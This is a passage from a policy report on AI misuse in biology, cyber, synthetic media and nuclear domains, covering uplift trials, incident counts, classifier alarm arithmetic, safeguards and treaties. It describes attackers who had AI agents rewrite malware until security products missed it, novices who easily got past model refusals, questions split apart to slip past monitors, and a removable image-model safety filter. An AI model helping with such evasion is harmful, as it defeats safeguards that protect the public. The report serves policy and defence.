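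Such cases are hard to cover with an incident-reporting rule. None of the five would have fallen under a duty to report confirmed misuse, and a duty to report all sensitive biology would bring in mostly legitimate work. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions it worries about, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Cyber: capability tests and real operations

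Cyber misuse leaves clearer traces, because attacks are frequent and a stolen database is hard to mistake for research. Capability tests are also more realistic, because models can look for flaws in software that people use, such as the Firefox browser. The strongest recent results, OpenAI's for GPT-6 Cyber, show what the model can do for vetted professionals, but not how much criminals gain from the models they can access.

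In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. When they gave faulty code to ChatGPT and Llama 2, an open-weight model, both pointed out the fault. Anthropic's September report describes attackers who had gone much further, but they used Claude, which Anthropic runs itself, so the report provides little evidence about what open-weight models add.

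One group of Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, health care, finance and government. They stole student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic describes far fewer breaches than targets. The group also had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one automated search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

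In a second case, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organizations, broke into at least 14, and built a search engine for personal data about supporters of a political movement. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk theft at one software company in hours.

Anthropic measures uplift in these cases by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed estimate without a control group, since nobody can rerun the campaigns without AI. Anthropic also sees only the attackers it caught using Claude. It analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and questioned the usual assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous they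 are.

AI seems to have increased the volume of attacks more than it added new methods. Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders. Ordinary duties, such as patching software and protecting passwords, would therefore still prevent many of these attacks. People still chose the targets, and they directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

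That answer is harder to apply to one operation, in which a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite it until they did not. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, and this method makes that much less effective. It also casts doubt on the assumption behind the low 2024 rating, that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence.

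### Synthetic media: counting the harm directly

Finding out whether AI helps people make fake pictures does not require a controlled trial. Researchers use trials to study biological misuse because they cannot wait for an attack and count the deaths, so they measure an earlier step and infer the rest. Sexual deepfakes require almost no inference, because the picture harms the person in it once someone makes and shares it, and investigators can count pictures, victims and complaints.

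Counting still needs a baseline. People made fake nudes with Photoshop long before the current models, and Kapoor and colleagues mention an older bot on the messaging service Telegram that produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The newer models made it much easier for people without technical skill to produce convincing images of a chosen person. Rule-writers need to know how many more victims that has created. The study of child sexual abuse material did so well in the table partly because it had a baseline. Less than 1% of the material on the forums it covered was photorealistic and computer-generated, and later counts can be compared with that figure. However, a rise may also come from better reporting, and victims who never learn of a picture do not appear in any count.

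Direct counting works less well when the harm depends on what an audience believes. Anthropic found a commercial operation that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, most of which drew little visible response. Anyone who judged the operation by the number of articles would have greatly overestimated its effect. For political fakes, a legislator would learn more from an experiment on whether viewers believe them and change their minds than from the number in circulation.

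### Nuclear: why so little is public

Amazon is one of the few developers to have published a measurement that includes nuclear weapons. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked there, recruited people with little training and had them plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with a search engine, some with a model, and some first without the model and then with it. This let the researchers measure separately how much a model helps in writing a plan and in improving one. Specialists who did not know which group had written a plan judged its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

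Some plans written with the model contained instructions that the specialists rated as good as an expert teacher's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive contamination without a nuclear explosion. Expert-level output is therefore a poor measure of uplift, since people with a search engine may do nearly as well. The result also gives reason to doubt any rule that sets one threshold for "CBRN" as a whole.

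The nuclear part of the trial covered obtaining material, moving it and taking it across a border. It left out building the weapon, so it offers no evidence about whether a model helps with design.

The gap is probably hard to close in public. Graders would need classified knowledge to mark answers about weapon design, which is why OpenAI does not study the subject fully on its own. Publishing the questions with their correct answers would leak secrets, and people could use even a bare score to work out which model to ask.

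Researchers also cannot run a hands-on trial for nuclear weapons. Hong and colleagues could have novices practise on a model procedure, but no safe exercise imitates obtaining uranium or plutonium. Legislators therefore have to trust an agency's account of tests they may not be able to read, and outside researchers cannot check that account.

### Which evidence can trigger a rule

Test results are an attractive trigger for duties in biology because they can come before anyone has been hurt. Developers already use tests this way. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with novices found notable uplift in planning to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

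If such a trigger requires a trial to find a statistically significant difference, a developer can avoid it by running a trial too small to detect one. Reflection acknowledges that its own trial's result was not statistically significant, and used it as one input among several. A better rule would require the developer to show that the plausible uplift stays below a stated limit, so that uncertainty counts against release. The models of mid-2025 would meet a limit of three times the unaided success rate but fail a limit of two times, based on the pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues. Trials that meet this standard are expensive, which would burden small developers. The results also go out of date as soon as a developer releases a better model.

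Observed incidents are a sound basis for rules on cyber misuse and synthetic media, where harm is frequent and each case leaves time to prepare for the next. Incidents can also show what the rules should require. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's report used access keys stolen from its customers, which supports requiring firms to protect those keys as carefully as their passwords. For biological and nuclear weapons, waiting for an incident before making rules may mean waiting for a catastrophe. Developers' records also don't cover attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

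The remaining argument is precaution, which means acting because nobody can rule out a very large harm. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance for current models. It therefore restricted a wide range of biological questions on Claude Fable 5 "out of an abundance of caution". The *International AI Safety Report* calls the underlying problem an evidence dilemma, because early rules may prove unnecessary and late ones may not help.

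Kapoor and colleagues would want evidence of marginal risk before accepting limits on open models, though they note that their framework does not weigh that risk against the benefits of release. The case for requiring such evidence is stronger in biology than in nuclear weapons. Vaccine researchers ask many of the questions that a biological attacker would ask, so a precautionary limit hinders legitimate work every day, and the rule should include the trial result that would lift it. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need to learn weapon design from a public chatbot, so a nuclear limit does little harm even though there is almost no public evidence that it is needed.

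## Estimating how often misuse happens and what alarms are worth

Trials can measure how much a model helps someone trying to do harm, but not how many people try. Rule-writers need that number too, because it largely determines how many of a classifier's alarms flag innocent people.

Agencies usually count victims or incidents per year, but a company that runs a classifier needs to know how many requests per million are harmful. Public counts seldom provide that rate, though they give an idea of how much the frequency of misuse differs across the four domains.

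### What the public counts include

The most direct count of sexual deepfakes comes from surveying children. *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), by UNICEF's research office Innocenti and its partners, surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of nine countries in 2024 and 2025. It asked whether anyone had used AI to make fake sexual images or videos of them in the past year. On average 2% said yes, ranging from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia. These answers imply about 1.1 million victims across the nine countries. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) gave an earlier figure of 1.2 million from the same project, but it covered 11 countries, so the lower number does not mean that the abuse declined.

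In a sample of 1,000, 2% is about 20 children, and Montenegro's figure is about four. Brazil supplies nearly half of the total. The survey is therefore good evidence that the victims number in the hundreds of thousands or more, but it doesn't reliably show which country has the worst problem. It probably undercounts victims, since a child may not know that a fake exists or may not want to tell an interviewer, and it leaves out adults.

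Across 21 countries, children reported fewer than 1% of cases of technology-facilitated sexual abuse to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about more than 40%. These figures exclude AI fakes, which the researchers analysed separately. If children report fakes as rarely, a ministry that relies on police records will see fewer than 1% of cases.

Reports can also rise faster than the abuse itself. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) gives an increase in US cases from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 67,000 in 2024. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the US tip line, published the same figures as counts of reports involving generative AI. Companies send most of the tip line's reports, so the total also depends on how hard they look for abuse.

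For cyber misuse, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of more than $16 billion. Most of the losses came from fraud, much of which involved no break-in. The count leaves out breaches that firms hide or that victims have not noticed. People who fall for a scam email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it.

Known biological attacks are so few that a list is more useful than a rate. In 1984 members of a religious movement in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo, apparently without making anyone ill. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Investigators at first blamed the Oregon outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the police learned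 of the Tokyo release only after the cult's later nerve gas attack. Other attempts may have failed unnoticed or passed for natural outbreaks.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside legal control. According to Nuclear Engineering International, states reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025. The agency judges that 359 of them had, or probably had, a link to trafficking or malicious use, and that 3,147 probably did not. The other 1,120 are in a group that, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, is for incidents where the reporting state gave too little information to decide. If all of these were linked to trafficking or malicious use, the total would be about four times as high as 359.

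Few of these incidents are relevant to nuclear weapons. Only 14% involved nuclear material, according to Physics Today. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine, which thieves may take for their resale or scrap value, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Confirmed traffickers typically had small quantities and wanted money.

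The yearly totals are also a poor guide to trends. States reported 147 incidents in 2024, three of which the IAEA (2025) considered likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. The total rose to 236 in 2025, but the agency attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything that year. The database does not show how many of the other 111 had nothing to report.

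None of these counts can be turned into a rate of harmful requests. A person who asks a chatbot about weapon design and gives up does not appear in any trafficking database, while one criminal using a model may cause thousands of complaints. Developers have the request logs, but they can count only the misuse they recognise, so the 832 accounts Anthropic banned are a minimum count of misuse even on its own service.

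### How many alarms are true

The share of a classifier's alarms that are true depends on three rates. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The formula is:

Share of alarms that are true = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

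The top line gives the true alarms as a fraction of all requests, and the bottom line adds the false alarms. The table works through four examples. **Every input is invented**, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Example | Requests (invented) | Harmful requests (invented) | Detection rate (invented) | False-alarm rate (invented) | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
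|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: chats with a general chatbot | 100 million | 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 10,500 |
| Biology: chats on biological subjects | 2 million | 20 | 95% | 0.5% | 19 | about 10,000 | about 0.2% |
| Cyber: security requests | 5 million | 5,000 | 80% | 20% | 4,000 | 999,000 | about 0.4% |
| Synthetic media: requests to an image service, some to undress a real person | 10 million | 50,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 47,500 | 9,950 | about 83% |

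In the nuclear example, the classifier catches 95% of the 10 harmful chats, or 9.5 on average. It also flags one in a thousand of the nearly 100 million harmless chats, or about 100,000. A person whose chat is flagged is therefore almost certainly innocent, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of all chats correctly.

The nuclear and image classifiers are equally accurate in these examples, but an image alarm is much more likely to be true because one in 200 image requests is harmful, compared with one in 10 million nuclear requests. Better detection would not help much with the nuclear alarms, because a classifier that caught all 10 harmful chats would still raise about 100,000 false alarms. To make half the alarms true, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 10.5 million.

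In the cyber example, alarms are unreliable mainly because the false-alarm rate is high. Defenders and attackers both ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of code, so a classifier that reads only the request has little evidence for telling them apart. Real false-alarm rates may be much lower or higher than 20%, so a regulator should ask for them as well as detection rates. A developer could meet a 95% detection requirement by flagging every request.

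### What an alarm can justify

A classifier can be useful even when only a small share of its alarms are true, but this limits what a company or an authority should do when an alarm goes off.

Automatic blocking can be reasonable even when nearly every alarm is false, provided that each mistake does little harm. In the nuclear example, the system blocks one harmless chat in a thousand. A student who is refused can find the same information in a textbook, and stopping the nine or ten harmful requests might matter a great deal. Blocking a fifth of harmless security requests is harder to defend, because it would refuse help nearly a million times to people who may be fixing the flaws that attackers use. Biology is in between, with only 10,000 false alarms in the example, but they would fall repeatedly on the same researchers.

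Banning a user or informing the police requires much stronger evidence. If companies had to report every nuclear alarm, the authorities would receive about 100,000 names to find ten people. The same duty would work far better for the image service, where about five alarms in six are true, although innocent users who were reported would need a way to appeal. A shared duty to report flagged users would therefore have very different effects in the four domains, even if every company followed it perfectly.

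Human review can separate true alarms from false ones, but it takes staff time. The estimates here assume that each set of requests in the table covers one year, that a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm and that a working year has 1,700 hours. Biology would need half of one reviewer's time, the image service about three reviewers, the nuclear alarms about five and the cyber alarms about 50. Each nuclear reviewer would read about 20,000 chats a year to find about two harmful ones. These reviewers may stop looking carefully because real cases are so rare, and they may need secret knowledge to recognise one.

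A second automatic check is cheaper. If another equally accurate classifier examined only the flagged nuclear chats, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 8% of the remaining alarms would be true. In practice, if the first classifier wrongly flags a homework question, the second is quite likely to do the same. A useful second check therefore has to examine something different, such as the whole conversation or the account's history.

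Identity checks can raise the base rate of misuse among requests from unverified users. Suppose the people behind 90% of the harmless security requests prove who they are and move to a separate service, as in the vetted-access programmes for security professionals. False alarms among everyone else would fall from 999,000 to 99,900, and the share of alarms that are true would rise from 0.4% to nearly 4%. That is still too low to treat an alarm as proof of guilt, but defenders would no longer receive most of the refusals. This depends on keeping attackers out of the vetted group, including those who use stolen accounts.

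Automatic blocking is easy to justify for the undressing requests. The classifier would still miss 2,500 harmful requests, so websites would also have to be required to remove the resulting pictures.

All four domains can share a duty to estimate and disclose how often misuse happens and how accurate the alarms are. A regulator could ask every developer for the volume of requests, the estimated number that are harmful, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Each domain's own rules should set the permitted response to an alarm.

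### Events that have never happened

No non-state group is known to have detonated a nuclear weapon. That does not make the probability zero, but the number of years without such a detonation limits how high it can plausibly be.

If the chance of an event is p every year, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher value would make a run that long even less likely. For a long record, the limit is close to 3 ÷ n. For the 81 years since 1945, it is 3 ÷ 81, or about 3.7% a year.

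This figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. The record fits a risk of 3.7% a year, but it fits a risk of one in a million even better. The limit is also less reassuring than it sounds, since a 3.7% annual risk would mean a 31% chance over ten years. It also depends on where the count begins. If the danger became serious only when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, there are 35 clear years and the limit rises to about 8.6%.

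To show with 95% confidence that a nuclear classifier's false-alarm rate is below one in 10.5 million, its designers would have to run it on more than 30 million harmless chats without a false alarm. Finding no false alarms in a few hundred test questions shows only that the rate is probably below about 1%.

The formula assumes that the yearly chance is constant, and AI may have changed it. Counting only the four years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gives an upper limit of about 53% a year, which rules out very little. (The shortcut of 3 ÷ n gives 75%, because it is accurate only for long records.) Even those four years include models much weaker than today's.

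How well the past record still applies depends on what kept attacks rare. If the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the material, a chatbot does little to remove it, and the 81-year record remains fairly informative. If biological attacks have been rare because too few people have the skills, a model that supplies those skills makes the past record a less reliable guide. For fake nudes, even figures from 2024 may be out of date, because the tools have become much easier to use.

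Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend thresholds with a margin of safety. Legislators should be wary of a rule such as "no model may raise the yearly risk of a biological attack above 0.1%", since developers could defend almost any estimate. A limit on measured uplift is easier to check, although it also needs a margin.

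### What experts expect

When the record of misuse is short, policymakers often ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 risks over three rounds. For each risk within their expertise, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years.

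The category "weapons and cyberattacks" tied with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), and 12% if they took pragmatic ones. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other category, and 22.1% picked disinformation and influence.

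This ranking cannot show which of the four domains deserves the strictest rules. Cyberattacks share one category with biological, nuclear and other weapons, so an expert who feared only cyberattacks and one who feared only a pandemic could give it the same score. Synthetic media has no category of its own, and faked voices and pictures can contribute to both disinformation and fraud. The high-ranking category "false information" does not cover this misuse, because it concerns AI systems that mislead people inadvertently.

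The 21% also covers catastrophes that don't involve mass deaths. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. A wave of cyberattacks could reach the financial threshold without killing anybody. The experts may also have been unusually worried, since many volunteered and each rated only the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting. They found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten.

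The experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, they gave the greatest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues connect this with the argument that one safeguard at the model could in principle reduce several risks at once. They did not ask whether such safeguards work, or how well in each domain.

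## Choosing where to intervene: the model, the user, the material or the platform

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides misuse into stages, called the Misuse Chain, to identify where someone could intervene. A person acquires the capabilities needed to do harm, carries out the misuse and causes harm, after which others can respond.

Suppose a schoolboy wants a fake nude picture of a classmate. Before the picture is made, the developer of an image generator can remove sexual images from its training data, as the makers of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 did, or block prompts that ask for nudity. Once the picture exists, a website can delete copies to limit how many people see it. Afterwards, the authorities can punish whoever made it, and legislators can change rules that did not protect the victim.

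The capabilities stage includes more than AI. Someone with a design for a toxin still needs ingredients, and someone running an influence campaign needs accounts that look genuine. A rule at this stage may therefore apply to chemical suppliers or social media companies rather than to AI models. It may also apply to what AI runs on, such as chips and cloud computing, whose sellers can check who their customers are.

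Some early measures make misuse easier to deal with later, though they don't prevent it. Anderljung and Hazell call this amending the misuse. An invisible watermark, for example, helps a website recognise a fake picture but doesn't stop anyone from generating one.

### What a restriction costs legitimate users

Nearly every restriction on misuse also hinders legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggest judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

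Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys value. (In their prose, Anderljung and Hazell define the second ratio the other way up, but the formula fits their argument better, since they want the ratio to be high.)

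This formula gives a threshold for each of the invented classifiers in the earlier worked examples, assuming that a block has the same effect on a harmful request as on a harmless one. The biological classifier stops 19 harmful chats and about 10,000 harmless ones, so it is worth having if the average harmful chat does more than about 530 times as much damage as the average harmless one does good. The threshold is about 250 for the cyber classifier, 10,500 for the nuclear one and 0.2 for the image service.

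Nuclear misuse is probably harmful enough to meet even its high threshold. A chat with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to 100,000 deaths would cause an expected 0.1 deaths, which most people would think worse than 10,500 refused homework questions. The cyber classifier makes far more mistakes than the biological one, but its threshold is lower because the example includes many more attackers. An average hacking request also does much less damage, however, so it may still fall short of that threshold.

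The effect of blocking a misuse is especially hard to estimate, because someone refused by one chatbot may ask another. If half of the blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere, all these thresholds double. If all of them do, the restriction burdens legitimate users without preventing any misuse.

### When restricting capabilities is justified

Measures later in the chain tend to be better targeted, because the people who apply them know more. A chatbot company that receives a question about breaking into a network often cannot tell whether the customer is defending it, whereas a prosecutor can find out whose network it was and what happened to it. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer later measures, but they describe three conditions that favour restricting capabilities.

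Early restrictions are easier to justify under three conditions. The first is that later measures are not good enough. Nuclear weapons are the standard case, since defence is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who can get the means to build them. The second is that the harm is large, either compared with the legitimate uses or in absolute terms. DeepNude, an application that removed clothes from photographs of people, had hardly any use worth protecting. Drug-discovery models have many legitimate uses, but their worst misuse is severe enough to justify spending heavily on a precise restriction. The third is that the restriction barely affects legitimate users. A watermark meets this condition, and so may a system that investigates users who repeatedly produce suspicious material instead of blocking on the basis of a single request.

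Anderljung and Hazell's abstract joins the three conditions with "and", suggesting that all must hold, while their fuller discussion treats each as a factor that strengthens the case for restrictions. Limits on using AI to search for software flaws could fail the stricter version, because patches can block attacks at a later stage and defenders make the same requests as attackers. They might pass the looser version if a successful attack could shut down a power grid. The looser version seems more useful to legislators, provided they explain which condition is unmet and why the others outweigh its absence.

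Even a justified restriction on a model may achieve little if others can rebuild the model. In 2021 two researchers listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours on an old laptop, using a drug-discovery program they had built from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell would still put such models behind a service that filters and logs their outputs, but they think checks by companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more.

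### Five safeguards and the evidence for them

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, groups developers' current practices into five types. It focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks by non-state actors. Post-training and filtering the training data change the model, while monitoring and access control apply to the running service. Evaluation before release informs decisions about the other four.

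Data filtering removes documents on dangerous subjects before a model can learn from them. The best evidence for it comes from biology. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* summarises a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, who found that simple filtering seems to keep unsafe knowledge out of a model, though questions remain. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit safety techniques, notes that a model can still produce the missing information if someone trains it in later or supplies it in the conversation. A chatbot that can search the web might therefore find what its developer removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experiments with training data are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

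Filtering training data looks less promising for cyber misuse, because a model learns to find flaws from the same code that helps it learn to repair them. For nuclear weapons, the most sensitive details are classified and should not be in the training data. Removing sexual images from the training data makes an image model worse at generating nudity, but users of an open-weight model can train it on new pictures.

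Post-training adjusts a model after its initial training, for instance by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Developers can use it in all four domains, but the knowledge stays in the model, and most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology trial got past the safeguards easily.

Public evidence on monitoring is strongest for biology and cyber, where OpenAI has published detection rates. Anthropic has also built a nuclear classifier with government help. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reduced the compute that monitoring takes by running a first check with probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and need a tiny fraction of the compute of a full classifier. Monitors still have trouble with context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes attackers who split a harmful question into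 several ordinary technical ones, and recommends verifying users because a conversation contains little context that an attacker cannot fake.

Existing vetted-access programmes show that companies can run such checks in cyber and biology, but not how many attackers the checks stop. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases got round its restrictions through resellers. In synthetic media, a company can verify who wants a picture without learning whether the person in it agreed.

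Evaluating a model does not prevent misuse by itself, so its value depends on how developers or regulators act on the result. In biology, trials contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and in cybersecurity, early warning signs led OpenAI to pause part of its training. Nuclear evaluations are secret, so outsiders cannot check their results. For synthetic media, a test can show that a model makes convincing fakes, but many models on the market already do.

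In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GovAI guide for policymakers, Clifford concludes that no available method is wholly reliable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also stresses in a brief on biological misuse that technical safeguards need complementary measures across society.

### What the weapons treaties show

States have long had to decide where to place checks on technology with both peaceful and military uses, and they settled on very different arrangements for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The last two columns of the table follow the ratings in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of 24 military technologies.

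| Weapons | Main treaty | Who inspects | Ease of telling military from civilian work | Place in the civilian economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The IAEA | Low | Small and separate |
| Chemical | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Low | Widespread |
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nobody | Low | Widespread |

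Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. If outsiders can't easily tell military work from civilian work, a treaty needs intrusive inspections. If the technology is spread through the armed forces or the economy, states resist those inspections because they may expose unrelated secrets.

The military and civilian uses of all three technologies are hard to tell apart, which explains why the treaties need inspectors but not why only two of the treaties have them. The second feature explains a good deal about the nuclear case. The same kinds of plant can serve power stations and weapons, but an inspector who visits one learns little about a country's other industries or its conventional forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, yet they also saw that inspections could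 reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Chemical and biological technology have the same ratings on both features, so something else must explain the difference. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe point to the industries involved. By the 1990s chemical manufacturing was mature and heavily regulated, with few secrets left that would help a competitor. Governments persuaded chemical companies to accept inspectors. But biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries and strongly opposed inspections.

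This explains the failure of later talks on biological inspections better than it explains the 1972 treaty, which states negotiated before genetic engineering became an industry. The negotiators left verification out largely because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. The United States, which had decided to end its own biological weapons programme, also thought the Soviets had little reason to cheat, but the Soviet Union went on to invest heavily in biological weapons. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, lists disputes over defensive research and export controls among the reasons the treaty still has no standing inspection system.

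The Chemical Weapons Convention is also a model for graded rules. It sorts chemicals into three lists, from warfare agents with almost no peaceful use to substances that industry uses widely, such as phosgene. Rules on which biological questions a chatbot may answer could similarly be strictest where legitimate demand is smallest.

States have considered limits on cyber weapons but have not agreed on any. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's argument, since the tools are hard to tell apart and computers are everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe expect the same for military AI and suggest regulating how states use it instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond only after the damage. Treaties bind governments, however, while most rules on misuse apply to companies and individuals, who cannot refuse an inspector on grounds of national sovereignty.

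*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose controlling advanced chips much as states control fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a weapon. Critics reply that AI is general-purpose and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. The comparison also fails in a way that matters for misuse, because every nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material, while any number of people can use a model trained once if the developer publishes its weights.

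### Open-weight models and the controls that remain

An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Restricting a closed model may therefore delay misuse by only some months. Closed models can also help open ones catch up. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that training open-weight models on harmless answers from a safeguarded model narrowed the gap in harmful capabilities by up to 71%.

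Most of GovAI's five safeguards stop being effective after an open release because the developer no longer controls the copies. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Licences are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

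Data filtering remains more effective after a model's weights are released, since the user would have to put the missing knowledge back. Evaluation before release becomes more important, because the developer cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, and evaluators should test what the model can do after fine-tuning. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model, because monitoring is so difficult afterwards.

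What remains outside the model differs greatly between domains.

| Domain | Control lost with open weights | Later control that remains | What the later control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Refusals and classifiers | Guarding and accounting for fissile material | Material that is already missing |
| Biological | Classifiers and vetted access for scientists | Checks on orders for made-to-order DNA | Suppliers that do not check |
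| Cyber | Monitoring and vetted access for security staff | Software fixes and network security | Systems that nobody updates |
| Synthetic media | Prompt filters and account bans | Removal by websites and app stores | Private messages and harm done before removal |

The controls that remain after a model is released are strongest for nuclear weapons, because a person with an open-weight model cannot build one without fissile material, whatever information the model provides. They are weaker for biological weapons, because DNA is much easier to obtain than plutonium and many companies make it. The case for filtering training data and for strict tests before an open release is therefore strongest in biology.

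Cyber defenders can fix a flaw whichever model found it, but millions of owners then have to install the fix. Experts disagree about who has the advantage in the meantime. OpenAI describes a brief window that may favour defenders, while Rescorla's draft *AI Security Policy* (2026) says attackers are ahead and may stay there for some time. The draft also says open-weight models from trusted developers are critical, because users of hosted models have to send their data to the provider. For cyberattacks, it may therefore be better to delay the release of a model's weights than to ban it, so that vetted defenders can first use the model to find and fix flaws.

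Platforms can still limit synthetic media after it is made, but usually only once a picture is online. Websites can compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abusive images, which catches copies but not new fakes. An app store can drop an undressing app, though its makers can offer it on a website instead. A repository that distributes open-weight models could refuse to host one built for undressing people, but copies already downloaded would still work. If a blackmailer sends a fake only to the person it depicts, platforms may never get the chance to remove it, and the victim has to rely on the police.

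## Rules for nuclear misuse

States have long controlled nuclear weapons by guarding the material and keeping the designs secret. Because a chatbot can supply information but not uranium, rules on AI mostly extend the controls on secrecy. In the United States, the law behind those controls is unusual and may already apply to text that a model generates.

### Guarded material and secret designs

States guard and count their stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts of countries that have promised not to build weapons. The inspectors' work covers material and plants, not a chatbot's answers. Nuclear-armed states have made some commitments about AI, but these concern their own forces and don't limit what a company's chatbot may tell its users. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), seven of the nine have said in some form that humans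 will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

National law governs nuclear secrecy. In the US, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers data about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department, which includes the NNSA, manages the category for the whole government. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires officials to keep reviewing which data they can release without undue risk, and data they release are no longer Restricted Data.

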